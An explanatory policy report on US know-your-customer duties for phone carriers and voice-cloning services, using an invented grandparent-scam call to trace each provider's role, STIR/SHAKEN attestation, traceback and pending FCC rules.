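# Know-your-customer duties for voice-cloning and telephone-service providers

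## How a call with a synthetic voice reaches a phone

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which began in banking, require a company to establish who its customers are and to watch for misuse, both before and while it serves them. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, now applies a version of these duties to companies that put calls on the phone network. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. Some companies that sell it run their own checks before they copy a voice.

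Telephone fraud can involve both voice-cloning and telephone-service providers. In *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, Bercu (2025) told a US House subcommittee that criminals already use cheap AI voice tools that imitate human pauses, laughter and apologies. Bercu, who directs the Industry Traceback Group, the telephone industry's body for finding the source of illegal calls, also described a shift from mass calling toward fewer, better-targeted calls. Several companies handle each such call, and each sees a different part of it, which limits what each can prevent.

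### The banking model

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 obliged US financial institutions to keep records and file reports that help investigators detect money laundering. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress amended it and told the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) recounts this history because the FCC wants telephone companies to borrow from it. The bank's duty has four parts:

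- Identify. To open an account, the bank collects a name, a physical address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth.
- Verify. Within a reasonable time after opening, the bank tests those details, either against documents or by comparing them with a credit bureau's file, a public database or another bank's reference. It also looks for the customer on government lists of known or suspected terrorists.
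- Monitor. The bank runs an anti-money-laundering program with a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits, and reports what investigators may need.
- Keep records. The bank holds the customer's information for five years after the account closes.

The telephone rule is looser. It requires the company that serves the caller to know its customers and keep illegal calls off its network, but lets the company choose how. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comment on a fixed list of details to collect, similar to the one banks use. The comparison with banking is imperfect, because a bank that discovers a false identity late can often still freeze the money in the account, while a phone company will already have carried the calls.

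### One call, company by company

Suppose that a fraudster who goes by the name Mark Ellis wants money from Joan Reed, a retired nurse in Ohio. Her grandson Sam posts videos online. Ellis plans to ring Joan in Sam's voice, tell her about a car crash and ask for bail money. (The people and companies in this case are invented.)

Ellis first uploads a minute of Sam's speech to a voice-cloning service and gets back a voice that reads out whatever he types. The company that runs the service can see his account details, his payment, the recording and every sentence he enters. It could refuse him an account, refuse to generate the lines about bail, or require a consent check, a step to try to confirm that Sam has agreed. But it cannot see whom Ellis will call. Ellis could also avoid the service by using an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. He would then make the voice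 on his own computer, and no company could refuse him.

To get onto the phone network, Ellis next opens an account with a company that sells a telephony API, an interface through which a customer's software places calls or sends texts. This company also puts the calls on the network, which makes it the originating provider. It can see more about Ellis than any other phone company on the path, including the name he gives, any identity document it asks for, his payment card, his computer's internet address and, once he starts calling, the number and timing of his calls. It could turn him away, limit him to a few calls a day until it trusts him, or close the account later. The FCC's KYC rule applies at this step.

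Ellis can get around even a careful check at this point by presenting another person's papers or taking over the account of an honest customer who has already passed the checks. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) told the FCC that originating companies reported a compromised customer account or system in about 7% of the traces the group completed in 2024.

Ellis then rents a telephone number with Joan's area code. The supplier can see who rents the number and how many others that customer has taken, and could refuse to supply numbers or limit how many the customer gets. The supplier is often not the company that will carry the calls. Numbers also pass through chains of leases and sub-leases, which can make it hard to tell who holds one at a given moment, as PTC's *International Traceback* points out. Bercu described larger operations that cycle through thousands of real, assigned numbers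 and use each only once or twice, before there is any reason for a detection system to flag it.

The originating provider seldom has a direct link to Joan's mobile company, so it hands the call from Ellis's software to an intermediate provider, which passes calls along without serving either the caller or the person called. That company hands the call to a second intermediate provider, which delivers it to Joan's company, the terminating provider. Price and reliability usually decide the route. Many real calls pass through more companies. The Industry Traceback Group counted an average of 4.9 hops in the calls it traced in 2024.

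An intermediate provider sees the calling number, the number called, the time and the company that handed the call over, but it cannot see that Ellis is the caller. It carries the call's audio but does not ordinarily listen to it. Its power lies in being able to decline traffic from a company with a bad record. The FCC's know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) duty requires a phone company to check the other phone companies from which it accepts calls. KYUP works best against bulk traffic, such as ten thousand short calls in an hour, because the calls form a pattern. It is less likely to catch Ellis's one call to Joan, which looks like any other.

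If Ellis had used a phone company abroad, the call would have entered the country through a gateway provider, the first domestic company to receive a call from outside. A gateway provider knows that the call is foreign and can refuse it if it shows a domestic number without good reason. A smaller share of traced calls now seems to come from abroad. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a software vendor's summary of a briefing to the FCC, reports that about half of traces ended abroad in 2020 and under a tenth in 2025. However, the companies declare their own location, so part of the fall may reflect foreign operators that present themselves as American.

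Ellis could also use a SIM box instead of the telephony API. A SIM box holds many mobile SIM cards and makes its calls appear to come from thousands of separate subscribers. Bercu noted that SIM boxes cost more to run than internet calling and usually need someone in the country, whom the police can arrest.

Joan's mobile company has the last chance to act. It can check the call request, other subscribers' complaints about the same number, and the score its software gives the call. It can then block the call or put a warning on the screen. If it does neither, Joan sees a local number when her phone rings, and she hears a synthetic copy of Sam's voice when she answers.

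### Spoofing and the signed token

So far Ellis has shown a number that he really rents, but he might prefer to show Sam's. The FCC defines spoofing as deliberately falsifying the information sent to a caller ID display to disguise the caller's identity. Spoofing is easy because of how networks pass calls along. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) explains that little more than the caller's claimed number travels from one network to the next, and that for decades the receiving network could not check that number. Companies cannot simply ban false numbers, because some have honest uses. For example, a business may show its main switchboard number on a call from a back-office line.

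Phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to digitally sign the calling number so that companies handling the call later can check it. The United States, Canada and France require it.

1. The originating provider receives the call and decides how much it can vouch for. It expresses this as an attestation level, A, B or C.
2. It writes a small data file, the token (in the standards, a "PASSporT"). The token holds the calling number, the number called, the time, the attestation level and a code for the point of origin. It also names the web address of the company's certificate, an electronic document that ties the company to a public key.
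3. It signs the token with a private key that only it holds. Write *m* for the token's contents, *k* for the private key and *K* for the matching public key. The company computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*). Anyone with *K* can then run Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *s* came from *k* and nobody has altered *m*.
4. It places the signed token in a header of the call request, the message that asks the next network to set up the call. The token travels with the request through the intermediate providers.
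5. Joan's mobile company fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved body issued it, runs the verification and compares the token with the number in the call request. It feeds the result, along with the attestation level and the signer's name, into the software that decides whether to block or label the call.

*SHAKEN* (Wendt and Barnes, 2019) sets out the token's format for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. A draft revision, also titled *SHAKEN* (IETF, 2026), keeps the attestation level and the origin code as the token's two distinctive fields. Every company that handles the token can read its contents, although the FCC describes the signing step as encryption.

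The attestation level is the most informative part of a call's signature. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, a set of proposals from May 2026, restates the industry's criteria. A company may sign at level A if it put the call on the internet-based network, can identify its customer, and has confirmed that the customer has a right to the number. Level B means that the company meets the first two conditions but has not confirmed the right to the number. Level C means that it knows only where the call entered its network, as with a call from abroad.

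Ellis rented his number from the company that carries his calls, so level A is correct. In other arrangements, the signer knows less. If Ellis rents the number from one company and places calls through another, the company that signs has no direct knowledge of his right to the number and should ordinarily choose B. If the telephony API company only resells another company's network, the network owner signs, and its customer is the reseller. The network owner may never have heard of Ellis, and there can be several resellers between them. The FCC thinks that unclear rules about how to close these gaps in the signer's knowledge cause many of the wrong attestations on real calls, and it proposed that the company that serves the caller directly should choose the level.

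### Who may sign

A signature is useful only if dishonest companies cannot easily get the right to make one. The industry governs that right itself, under standards such as *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2025), published by the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a trade standards body. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the policies. A Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, applies them and issues each approved phone company a permit called the Service Provider Code token. The phone company takes the permit to a Certification Authority, which issues the certificates. There were 11 approved Certification Authorities in April 2026. Certificates expire, and a company must show its permit again to renew them, so a company whose permit has been revoked cannot get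 new ones.

To get a permit, a company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code, and a filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, an FCC register. The smallest companies pay $450 a year. In May 2026, the FCC objected that the policy includes no check on whether an applicant is a legitimate business. It proposed vetting applicants' owners, addresses and past investigations, much as a bank would vet a corporate customer.

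In its report for 2025, STI-GA counted 99 permits revoked over unpaid fees and 99 over missing revenue data; 60 of those companies paid or filed and got their permits back. Another seven companies faced revocation after the FCC deleted their database filings. According to the FCC, STI-GA had never permanently revoked a permit on its own initiative because a company signed calls falsely. STI-GA acted after FCC enforcement cases, and it says that other companies it challenged corrected their signing.

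Even so, more than 550 companies joined in 2025, bringing the total to more than 1,900, after the FCC required each company with a duty to sign calls to use its own certificate instead of a contractor's. As a result, the signer's name on a call now identifies the phone company responsible.

### Lost signatures and honest signatures on dishonest calls

The token can travel only in the call requests that internet-based networks use, because older telephone links have no place to put it. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with a network of six companies and two routes between the same pair of phones. On one route, every link is internet-based and the token arrives. On the other, the second company converts the call for an older link, which strips out the token, so the last company receives an unsigned call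 even though the originating provider did everything right. Tokens are also lost on internet-based links, because many companies end each incoming call at the edge of their network and build a new request for the next stretch to apply their own routing and billing.

The industry approved a workaround in 2021. Before sending a call over an old link, a company stores the token in a database, and a company further along looks it up by the calling and called numbers. Adei and colleagues say this system is still in early deployment. They object to its design because the database that receives a token copies it in readable form to every other such database in the country, so many outsiders could learn who calls whom. They built and tested an alternative that lets only companies on the call's path read the record and adds a fraction of a second to call setup.

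If Ellis's token does arrive intact, Joan's mobile company verifies it and finds a level A signature from a real company for a number that Ellis has every right to use. All of this information is accurate, but the call is still fraudulent. The signer has vouched for the number and, through the certificate, for its own identity, but not for the customer's reason for calling, and the token contains nothing about the voice. Prasad and colleagues compare the signature to a postmark, which shows where a letter entered the mail but not who wrote it. At level A the signer does claim to know its customer, but that can mean knowing no more than a name and a payment card, depending on how well the company does its KYC.

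Some signing providers also vouch for callers they have not checked. The FCC found in 2024 that Lingo Telecom had signed nearly 4,000 spoofed calls at level A, all carrying an imitation of President Biden's voice. Caller authentication therefore depends on signing providers to check their customers and report the results honestly.

### Tracing the call back

Joan sends the money, then reaches the real Sam and reports the call to the police. The police have her number, the number on her screen and the time. Her mobile company cannot tell them who called, because each network records only where it received the call from.

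Traceback finds the source of a call by asking each company in turn who handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group's *Policies and Procedures* (2022) describes the steps. The group accepts cases from phone companies, call-scoring firms, law enforcement and organizations that scammers impersonate. It also uses honeypots, which are sets of unused phone numbers kept to record unsolicited calls. Staff enter Joan's call in an online portal, which notifies her mobile company. That company searches its records and names the second intermediate provider. The portal notifies the second intermediate provider, which names the first, which names the originating provider. The originating provider finds Ellis's account. An FCC rule gives every domestic company 24 hours to answer a request. According to Bercu, a trace that once took months now takes hours or days.

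A signature that survives until the call arrives should shorten the trace because it identifies the signer, but someone still has to confirm that the signer originated the call. In 2024 the Industry Traceback Group could identify a signing company in 70% of its traces, and the signer was also the originating provider in 55%. In 336 traces of calls with a level A signature, the signer and the originating provider were different companies, although level A is reserved for the company that put the call on the network.

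Traces fail in several ways. A company may ignore the request, as 77 companies did at least three times each in 2024. It may reply that it has no record of the call, an answer the group hears more and more often. The trail may run abroad, where a US deadline has little force. Or the company named as the previous hop may be an impostor that registered a web domain resembling a real provider's and won business under that name. The group now holds the company that accepted the impostor's traffic responsible, which gives that company a reason to check more carefully next time.

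The trace of Ellis's call succeeds, and the originating provider can close his account that day, but the police may still be unable to find him. Except in emergencies, they need a court order or similar legal process before the group will disclose a customer's records, and those records are only as reliable as the check the provider made when he signed up. A verified identity and a payment trail could lead to his arrest, but the police can't find him from an invented name and a prepaid card, and he can open another account elsewhere.

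Another limit is that few calls are traced. The Industry Traceback Group ran 5,014 traces in 2024, while the United States receives billions of robocalls (automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice) every month. This matters less for a mass campaign, because one trace can expose the source of millions of calls. A caller like Ellis makes few calls, so tracing one of them stops few others. The group nonetheless ran 1,408 traces of targeted live calls in 2024, up from 607 in 2023.

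### The register that holds the system together

The FCC uses the Robocall Mitigation Database to deal with phone companies that welcome customers who make illegal calls, because closing one customer's account leaves such a company free to serve others. Every phone company must file a statement of how far it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN and a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network, including how it checks its upstream providers. Other companies may accept calls only from those with a filing. If the FCC removes Ellis's originating provider from the database, the first intermediate provider and all other phone companies must stop accepting its calls.

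The database thus lets investigators look up companies and provides a way to disconnect them. It held 10,872 filings in April 2026, several times the number of companies that can sign calls, partly because resellers without their own networks don't have to sign. Like a poor customer check, it can let in companies that misrepresent themselves. Bercu described networks of shell companies that file with misleading credentials, send traffic until someone notices, and return under a new name.

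The evidence on abuse bears on five controls along this path:

- consent checks, by which a voice-cloning service tries to confirm Sam's agreement before it copies his voice;
- customer checks, by which the originating provider vets Ellis and the intermediate providers vet the company that serves him;
- caller authentication, by which the originating provider signs his number and Joan's mobile company verifies the signature;
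- traceback with disconnection, by which the industry finds the companies that let such calls in and the FCC can cut them off;
- blocking at the border, by which a gateway provider refuses foreign calls that show domestic numbers without good reason.

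## What the law requires of phone and voice-cloning companies

United States law already requires the company that puts Ellis's call on the network to know who he is, but lets the company decide how to find out. It does not require the same of the company that copies Sam's voice. In 2026 the FCC set out to replace the open-ended telephone duty with specific steps, most of which are still proposals. These proposals are easy to mistake for rules because the FCC's commissioners vote to "adopt" a proposal before asking for public comment, then vote again later to adopt a rule.

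| Measure | Who checks whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rule, 47 CFR 64.1200(n)(4) | The originating provider checks its callers, by its own methods | In force |
| Upstream rule, 47 CFR 64.1200(n)(5) | Each phone company checks the companies that hand it calls, by its own methods | In force |
| Customer identification | The originating provider checks its callers against a fixed list | Proposed April 30, 2026 |
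| Upstream checks and attestation | Each phone company checks its upstream providers against a fixed list | Proposed May 20, 2026 |
| Database screening | The FCC screens the phone companies that file | Proposed July 22, 2026 |
| Direct access to numbers | The FCC screens internet-phone companies that want numbers | Adopted as rules November 19, 2026 |

In late July the FCC still described the customer and upstream measures as proposals, and it does not appear to have issued a final customer rule by early December.

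### The duties in force

The customer rule requires an originating provider to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. Those measures must include knowing the customers and exercising due diligence over how they use the service. The FCC (2026) treats these as two obligations, and a provider that fails at either breaks the rule. A provider would break it, for example, if it copied Ellis's passport but ignored ten thousand suspicious calls from his account, or if it watched his traffic closely but could not name him.

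The rule sets no test for whether a measure is effective. It is also unclear how the rule applies to existing customers. The FCC has asked whether a customer whose contract renews automatically counts as "renewing," and how often people renew phone contracts.

The upstream rule is weaker. A phone company must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies handing it calls do not use it to carry "a high volume of illegal traffic." The duty covers only companies, foreign or domestic, that hand it calls directly. The second intermediate provider on the way to Joan must therefore check the first, but has no duty to check Ellis's originating provider. Carrying one fraudulent call to Joan would not breach the rule, because it concerns high volumes.

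Phone companies must now renew their Robocall Mitigation Database filings each year, and false or inaccurate data has carried a base fine of $10,000 since February 2026, according to the law firm Lerman Senter's notice *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*. The FCC can raise or lower the base fine to suit the case.

Some companies may not realize that they have these duties. A business that sells a telephony API, for example, can easily think of itself as a software company and of its supplier as the phone company. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) interprets "voice service" as already including dialing platforms, cloud services and call centers, to the extent that they let customers talk over the phone network using North American numbers. The FCC presents this as a clarification of existing law. The law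 firm Wiley, which advises companies on these rules, calls it a significant expansion in *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). If the FCC is right, a platform that never filed or checked anyone may have been breaking the rules for years.

Even the broad reading does not seem to cover a voice-cloning service that only returns an audio file, because the service does not connect anyone to the phone network. It could cover a product that both generates the voice and places the call.

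### What the FCC would have providers ask their customers

The April 2026 notice would give the customer rule the detail it lacks, but the FCC formally proposes only the fine. It "seeks comment" on the rest, which means it is testing ideas without committing to them.

The originating provider would collect and keep each new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and alternate telephone number before giving them access. The FCC asks whether to add a date of birth, as banks do. It also asks whether to reject post office boxes, virtual offices, mail-forwarding services and hosted servers as addresses, because bad actors often use them to hide.

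For a high-volume customer, the provider would also have to record how the customer plans to use the service, such as for marketing or a political campaign, and the IP address each call will come from. It might also have to collect an employer or business registration number, which the FCC's 2024 settlement with Lingo Telecom required for business accounts. The FCC has not decided what counts as high volume. One possible definition it offers is more calls than an individual or small business would typically make, but it also asks whether an industry standard would be better.

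The provider would then verify the customer's information. For an ordinary customer, this could mean checking a copy of a government ID. For a high-volume customer, the FCC lists company formation records, a state certificate of good standing, outside records of the address, proof that the telephone number is active, and evidence of a real business, such as a shop or website.

The FCC tentatively concludes that certain warning signs should prompt a closer look:

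- an address that belongs to a registered agent, a virtual office, a private home or a location with no link to the customer;
- no visible business, or a website that someone has only just created;
- a recently created email address, or one tied to a template website;
- no registration in the state where the company says it is located or incorporated;
- payment by a method that is hard to trace, such as cryptocurrency.

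Several items on this list describe honest start-ups as well as fraudsters. A new company run from a spare bedroom would match at least two, so a match is a better reason to ask further questions than to refuse service.

Checks could continue after the customer signs up. The FCC expects providers to notice when a supposedly American company sends calls from a foreign internet address, or when a dormant account suddenly starts calling in bulk. The provider might then contact the customer, compare the customer's details with a credit agency's file or ask for a bank reference. Alternatively, providers could re-check every customer at a fixed interval, perhaps yearly. Checks triggered by suspicious activity are more likely to catch an account that a criminal has taken over, because the original customer's papers would still pass an annual review.

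Providers would keep the records for four years after the customer leaves. The government has the same amount of time to bring a case over spoofing or intentional violations of the robocall law. Banks must keep their records for five years.

#### The fine and the safe harbor

The proposed base fine is $2,500 per call. The FCC prefers this to a fine per customer because it ties the penalty to the number of illegal calls. If a provider let one customer make 10,000 illegal calls, the calculation would start at $25 million, rather than at the single base amount that would apply under a per-customer fine.

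The same arithmetic makes the fine a weak deterrent against fraud like Ellis's. His provider would face a starting fine of $2,500 for his call to Joan, however much money she lost, and only if somebody traced the call and the FCC brought a case.

The FCC asks whether, instead of setting fixed requirements, it should publish baseline guidance that would act as a safe harbor, protecting companies that follow it from enforcement. It also raises the idea of a safe harbor for providers that hire an accredited third party to verify identities, or that run an effective automated system for spotting bad customers. A safe harbor for automated systems is difficult to design because someone would have to decide what makes a system effective, which the current rule already leaves open.

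Other ideas in the notice would make enforcement less dependent on fines. Providers could certify their customer checks in the database or pay for an independent audit. Every company further along a call's path could be required to block calls from an originating provider that fails to check its customers. The FCC asks whether this blocking is technically possible, since a company far down the path may not know where a call began.

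If the FCC adopts rules, they might take effect six months after the White House budget office approves the paperwork, and apply mainly to customers who join or renew after that. Providers could have to check existing high-volume customers earlier.

### Stricter duties between phone companies

In May 2026, the FCC turned from callers to upstream providers and proposed removing the words "high volume" from the upstream rule. A phone company would then have to take affirmative, effective measures to prevent an upstream provider from sending it any illegal calls.

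Suppose that Ellis's originating provider wants to start handing calls to an intermediate provider. Under the proposal, the intermediate provider would have to go through five stages:

1. It collects information directly from the applicant. This includes the company's legal name, any names it used in the past three years, a real place of business, bank and payment details, and the identity of everyone who owns 10% or more. Owners and managers supply copies of identity documents, and the company discloses investigations from the past five years.
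2. It reviews whether the applicant complies with FCC rules, including whether it has a proper database filing.
3. It verifies that the information is genuine.
4. It monitors the applicant's traffic after the contract begins.
5. It refuses or ends service if the applicant is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls.

The company would repeat the review before renewing the contract and whenever it learned something worrying. The rules would take effect at least a year after publication, and the company would have to review existing contracts once within the following six months.

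The FCC gives two reasons for demanding more of providers when they deal with other phone companies than when they deal with ordinary callers. There are far fewer phone companies to check than callers; Americans had about 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024. Phone companies also know the rules and have a strong reason to answer questions, because their calls will not go through otherwise.

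The illegal traffic may be even more concentrated. David Frankel, who runs the conferencing company ZipDX, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls his company analyzed, and 45 carriers for 90% of the problematic ones. These figures come from one company's sample, but if they hold more widely, a phone company could stop many illegal calls by dropping a few upstream providers already known to the industry.

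The May notice would also write the industry's three attestation levels into FCC rules. Phone companies could no longer accept unsigned calls over internet-based links, and intermediate providers would have to sign unsigned calls that reach them over older links. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), companies would also have to notify the FCC and the industry's governance board when they reasonably believe that another provider is sending illegal calls or breaking the signing rules. At present, a company that drops a bad upstream provider does not have to warn its competitors.

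### Numbers and the database

Ellis also needed a telephone number. An internet-phone company can get numbers either from a traditional carrier or directly from the administrators who hand them out. The FCC opened the direct route in 2015 to lower costs and increase competition, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Weighs New Security Checks for Direct U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026).

The FCC has since tightened that route in stages. Companies that applied on or after August 8, 2024 had to make extra promises about robocalls. In a December 2025 order, the FCC (2025) required the same promises from companies that already had direct access, and made them disclose who owns and controls them. Each company must certify that it will not use its numbers to knowingly assist illegal robocalls or spoofing, according to a later FCC (2026) guide. A dishonest company can still sign, so the certification is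 useful mainly afterward, when the FCC can hold the company responsible for the false statement as well as the calls.

On November 19, 2026, the FCC adopted further final rules that require new national-security certifications from new and existing holders, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The rules also cut off direct access to US phone numbers for China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). The draft also covered internet-phone companies that use equipment from firms on the FCC's national-security list, such as Huawei and ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026).

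The FCC linked the order to "bad actors" behind illegal robocalling campaigns. China's commerce ministry replied that the decision had no factual basis and broke the principle of non-discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access* (2026). Much of the case for the ban concerns espionage, so the ban is a poor guide to how well number checks reduce fraud. The ban also covers only one of the two routes to a number. In 2026, the FCC opened a separate proceeding on how companies obtain and resell numbers, which is closer to Ellis's situation because he rented his from a supplier and never dealt with an administrator.

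The FCC voted 3-0 in July 2026 to propose the database changes, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC proposes strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). It had found that companies claimed in 6,689 database filings to have fully or partly adopted STIR/SHAKEN, but only 2,143 companies had permission to sign calls. Some related companies may share a permit, and the FCC asked whether they do and whether that is allowed. The gap at least shows that a filing is weak evidence of what a company does.

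The FCC proposes to make companies certify that they have not given it false information. It also asks whether to screen filings before they appear in the register, and whether to demand a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company does not. It proposes to remove companies for egregious conduct without first giving them a chance to correct the problem, and asks about a formal ban on re-entry to deal with operators who return under new names. The American Bankers Association supported the proposal, and Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reported that 49 attorneys general had sent suggestions.

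### Fines without a jury

A fine of $2,500 per call deters companies only if the FCC can collect it. The FCC normally accuses a company in writing, reads its written defense and then votes on a fine without a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the accused to a jury. Phone companies then raised the same argument against the FCC.

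Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about fines against phone companies over the sale of customers' location data. The Fifth Circuit threw out a $57 million fine against AT&T. The Second Circuit upheld a fine of about $47 million against Verizon, and the D.C. Circuit upheld $92 million in fines against T-Mobile and Sprint.

If a company refuses to pay an FCC fine, the Justice Department must sue to collect it, and the company can have a jury trial in that suit. The Second and D.C. Circuits ruled that this option satisfied the Constitution, but the Fifth Circuit ruled that the jury came too late because the FCC had already found the company liable. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the AT&T and Verizon decisions.

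A right to a jury before any fine would hurt the FCC most in cases against small providers, where a trial can cost more than the government will recover. The court cases over this right concern fines and do not directly affect the FCC's power to remove a company from the database, which is a heavier sanction for a company whose whole business is carrying calls.

### Objections to stricter telephone checks

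The April proposal would have providers collect a government identification number from every new or renewing customer, including someone who wants a single phone line. The privacy objection is partly that hackers could steal this data from phone companies, which are attractive targets. In late 2024 the US government said that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had stolen Americans' call records from telecommunications firms. Identity documents kept for four years after each customer leaves would give such a group more to steal.

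Some people, such as someone hiding from a violent partner or an employee calling a reporter, have good reasons to avoid leaving a record. Many of them can now buy a prepaid SIM card for cash. The FCC asks whether it can require identity checks on these cards without making affordable service harder to get for millions of people.

One reply is that the provider would know the caller's identity but need not show it to the person called, and investigators would ordinarily need a subpoena or other legal process to obtain it. This helps callers who fear the person they are calling, but does little for those who fear the authorities or a dishonest employee of the phone company. In April, the FCC asked whether existing safeguards would be enough, and in its May notice it said its rules should not force companies to collect sensitive data "without corresponding safeguards."

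A better reply is to demand documents only from high-volume customers, most of whom the FCC expects to be businesses. That would avoid most of the loss of privacy and still cover mass-calling campaigns, but it would miss Ellis, who needs only one line and a few calls. As fraud moves from mass calling to targeted calls, the FCC will find it harder to write one rule that both protects anonymous callers and catches people like him.

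Cost is the main worry for small providers, which make up 91% of wired carriers (4,276 of 4,682) by the FCC's count. The FCC tentatively concludes that the extra cost will be minimal because many originating providers already check their customers. That is a prediction, and the cost would vary widely between firms. Providers that already run good checks would pay little and change little. Most of the cost, and most of any benefit, would come from providers that now do almost nothing to check their customers.

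The FCC is considering a longer deadline for small firms. It also asks whether providers could rely on existing sources such as credit reports, as banks may in some circumstances, instead of collecting every document themselves. Either change would help honest small companies. Exempting all small providers would be a mistake, because an operator who wants to carry illegal calls can easily set up a small company.

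The last dispute is over how much the rules should prescribe. The FCC long declined to name specific measures for upstream checks, so that companies could choose what worked and adapt as criminals changed tactics. Fraudsters can also use a fixed list to learn exactly which papers to forge.

The argument for prescriptive rules is about providers' incentives. The FCC's May notice quotes comments in which several companies said that some providers would rather not know their customers. Most of the comments were filed in an earlier proceeding on displaying verified caller names. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, wrote that originating carriers earn money on "traffic volume, not traffic integrity." ZipDX described companies that accept any customer who pays the bill. The National Consumer Law Center said that other companies kept carrying scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco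 after repeated traces had identified it.

These comments support different remedies. Numeracle doubted that originating providers could be trusted to run the checks even under detailed rules, a view that would benefit outside verifiers like itself. Transaction Network Services, which sells call analytics, asked for clearer guidance, and Verizon supported having the FCC help develop best practices. The consumer group wanted companies to know their traffic and block calls of unknown legality, an approach that focuses more on callers' behavior than on their identity.

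The evidence about incentives is a good reason to require a minimum list of steps, since a company that prefers not to know will use any freedom to avoid finding out, but it is a poor reason to give companies a safe harbor for completing the list. The May proposal handles this better than the April options because companies would have to take the listed steps and would remain responsible for responding to new tactics. A small provider would therefore face some uncertainty, since it could do everything on the list and still be fined.

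### Voice-cloning companies

China imposes the most direct identity duty on companies that make synthetic speech. Its Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Services, in force since January 2023, cover tools that generate or alter text, images, video and sound. Article 9 requires providers to verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or a business registration code, and bars them from letting unverified users publish through their services. Chinese phone companies must register subscribers under their real names, so a voice service that checks a mobile number relies on the phone company's earlier identity check.

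Article 14 requires a provider that lets users edit faces or voices to prompt the user to inform the person concerned and obtain their separate consent. The provider does not have to contact that person or confirm that they consented. In Ellis's case, the company would have to identify Ellis, but it could satisfy Article 14 by showing him a notice to ask for Sam's consent. Article 17 separately requires a conspicuous label on services that imitate voices if the result could confuse or mislead the public.

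Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-detectable form, and requires professional users of those systems to disclose deepfakes. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market. The article does not require companies to identify their users or check that the person imitated has agreed. A mark in the audio would help Joan only if it was still detectable after transmission over the phone network and her phone company or handset checked for it.

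American measures mostly deal with liability after harm has occurred. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so a caller generally needs the recipient's prior consent to use one. That duty applies to Ellis, who will ignore it, and not to the maker of the voice-cloning tool.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, can make a company liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's likeness or voice without that person's authorization. A general voice-cloning service can argue that its main purpose is authorized copying, and a working consent check would help it prove that. The law therefore gives companies a reason to check consent, but it doesn't require them to do so or to identify their customers.

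The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, targeted products designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed holding companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, will be used to impersonate people. Under a standard like "reason to know," a company that investigates its customers may learn facts that make it liable, while a company that asks nothing can plead ignorance. A KYC duty removes that advantage by making the failure to ask a violation.

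A voice-cloning company in the United States can therefore sell Ellis a copy of Sam's voice without checking who Ellis is, and neither the Tennessee law nor the EU's labeling article would require it to check. Extending the telephone rule to voice-cloning companies would cover hosted services, which have accounts, payments and logs to inspect, but not open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

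## Why regulators put duties on intermediaries, and when this should work

Punishing Ellis is the most direct way to stop him, but the threat does little to deter him if the police are unlikely to find him. A court order to repay Joan is worth nothing once he has spent the money. The company that carries his calls is easier to find and usually has more to lose, so regulators make it responsible for checking him, even if it knew nothing of the fraud.

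### The theory of gatekeepers

Legal scholars call a company in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the framework to internet companies and restated Kraakman's four tests for when such a duty makes sense:

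1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as honest customers who face delays or refusals.

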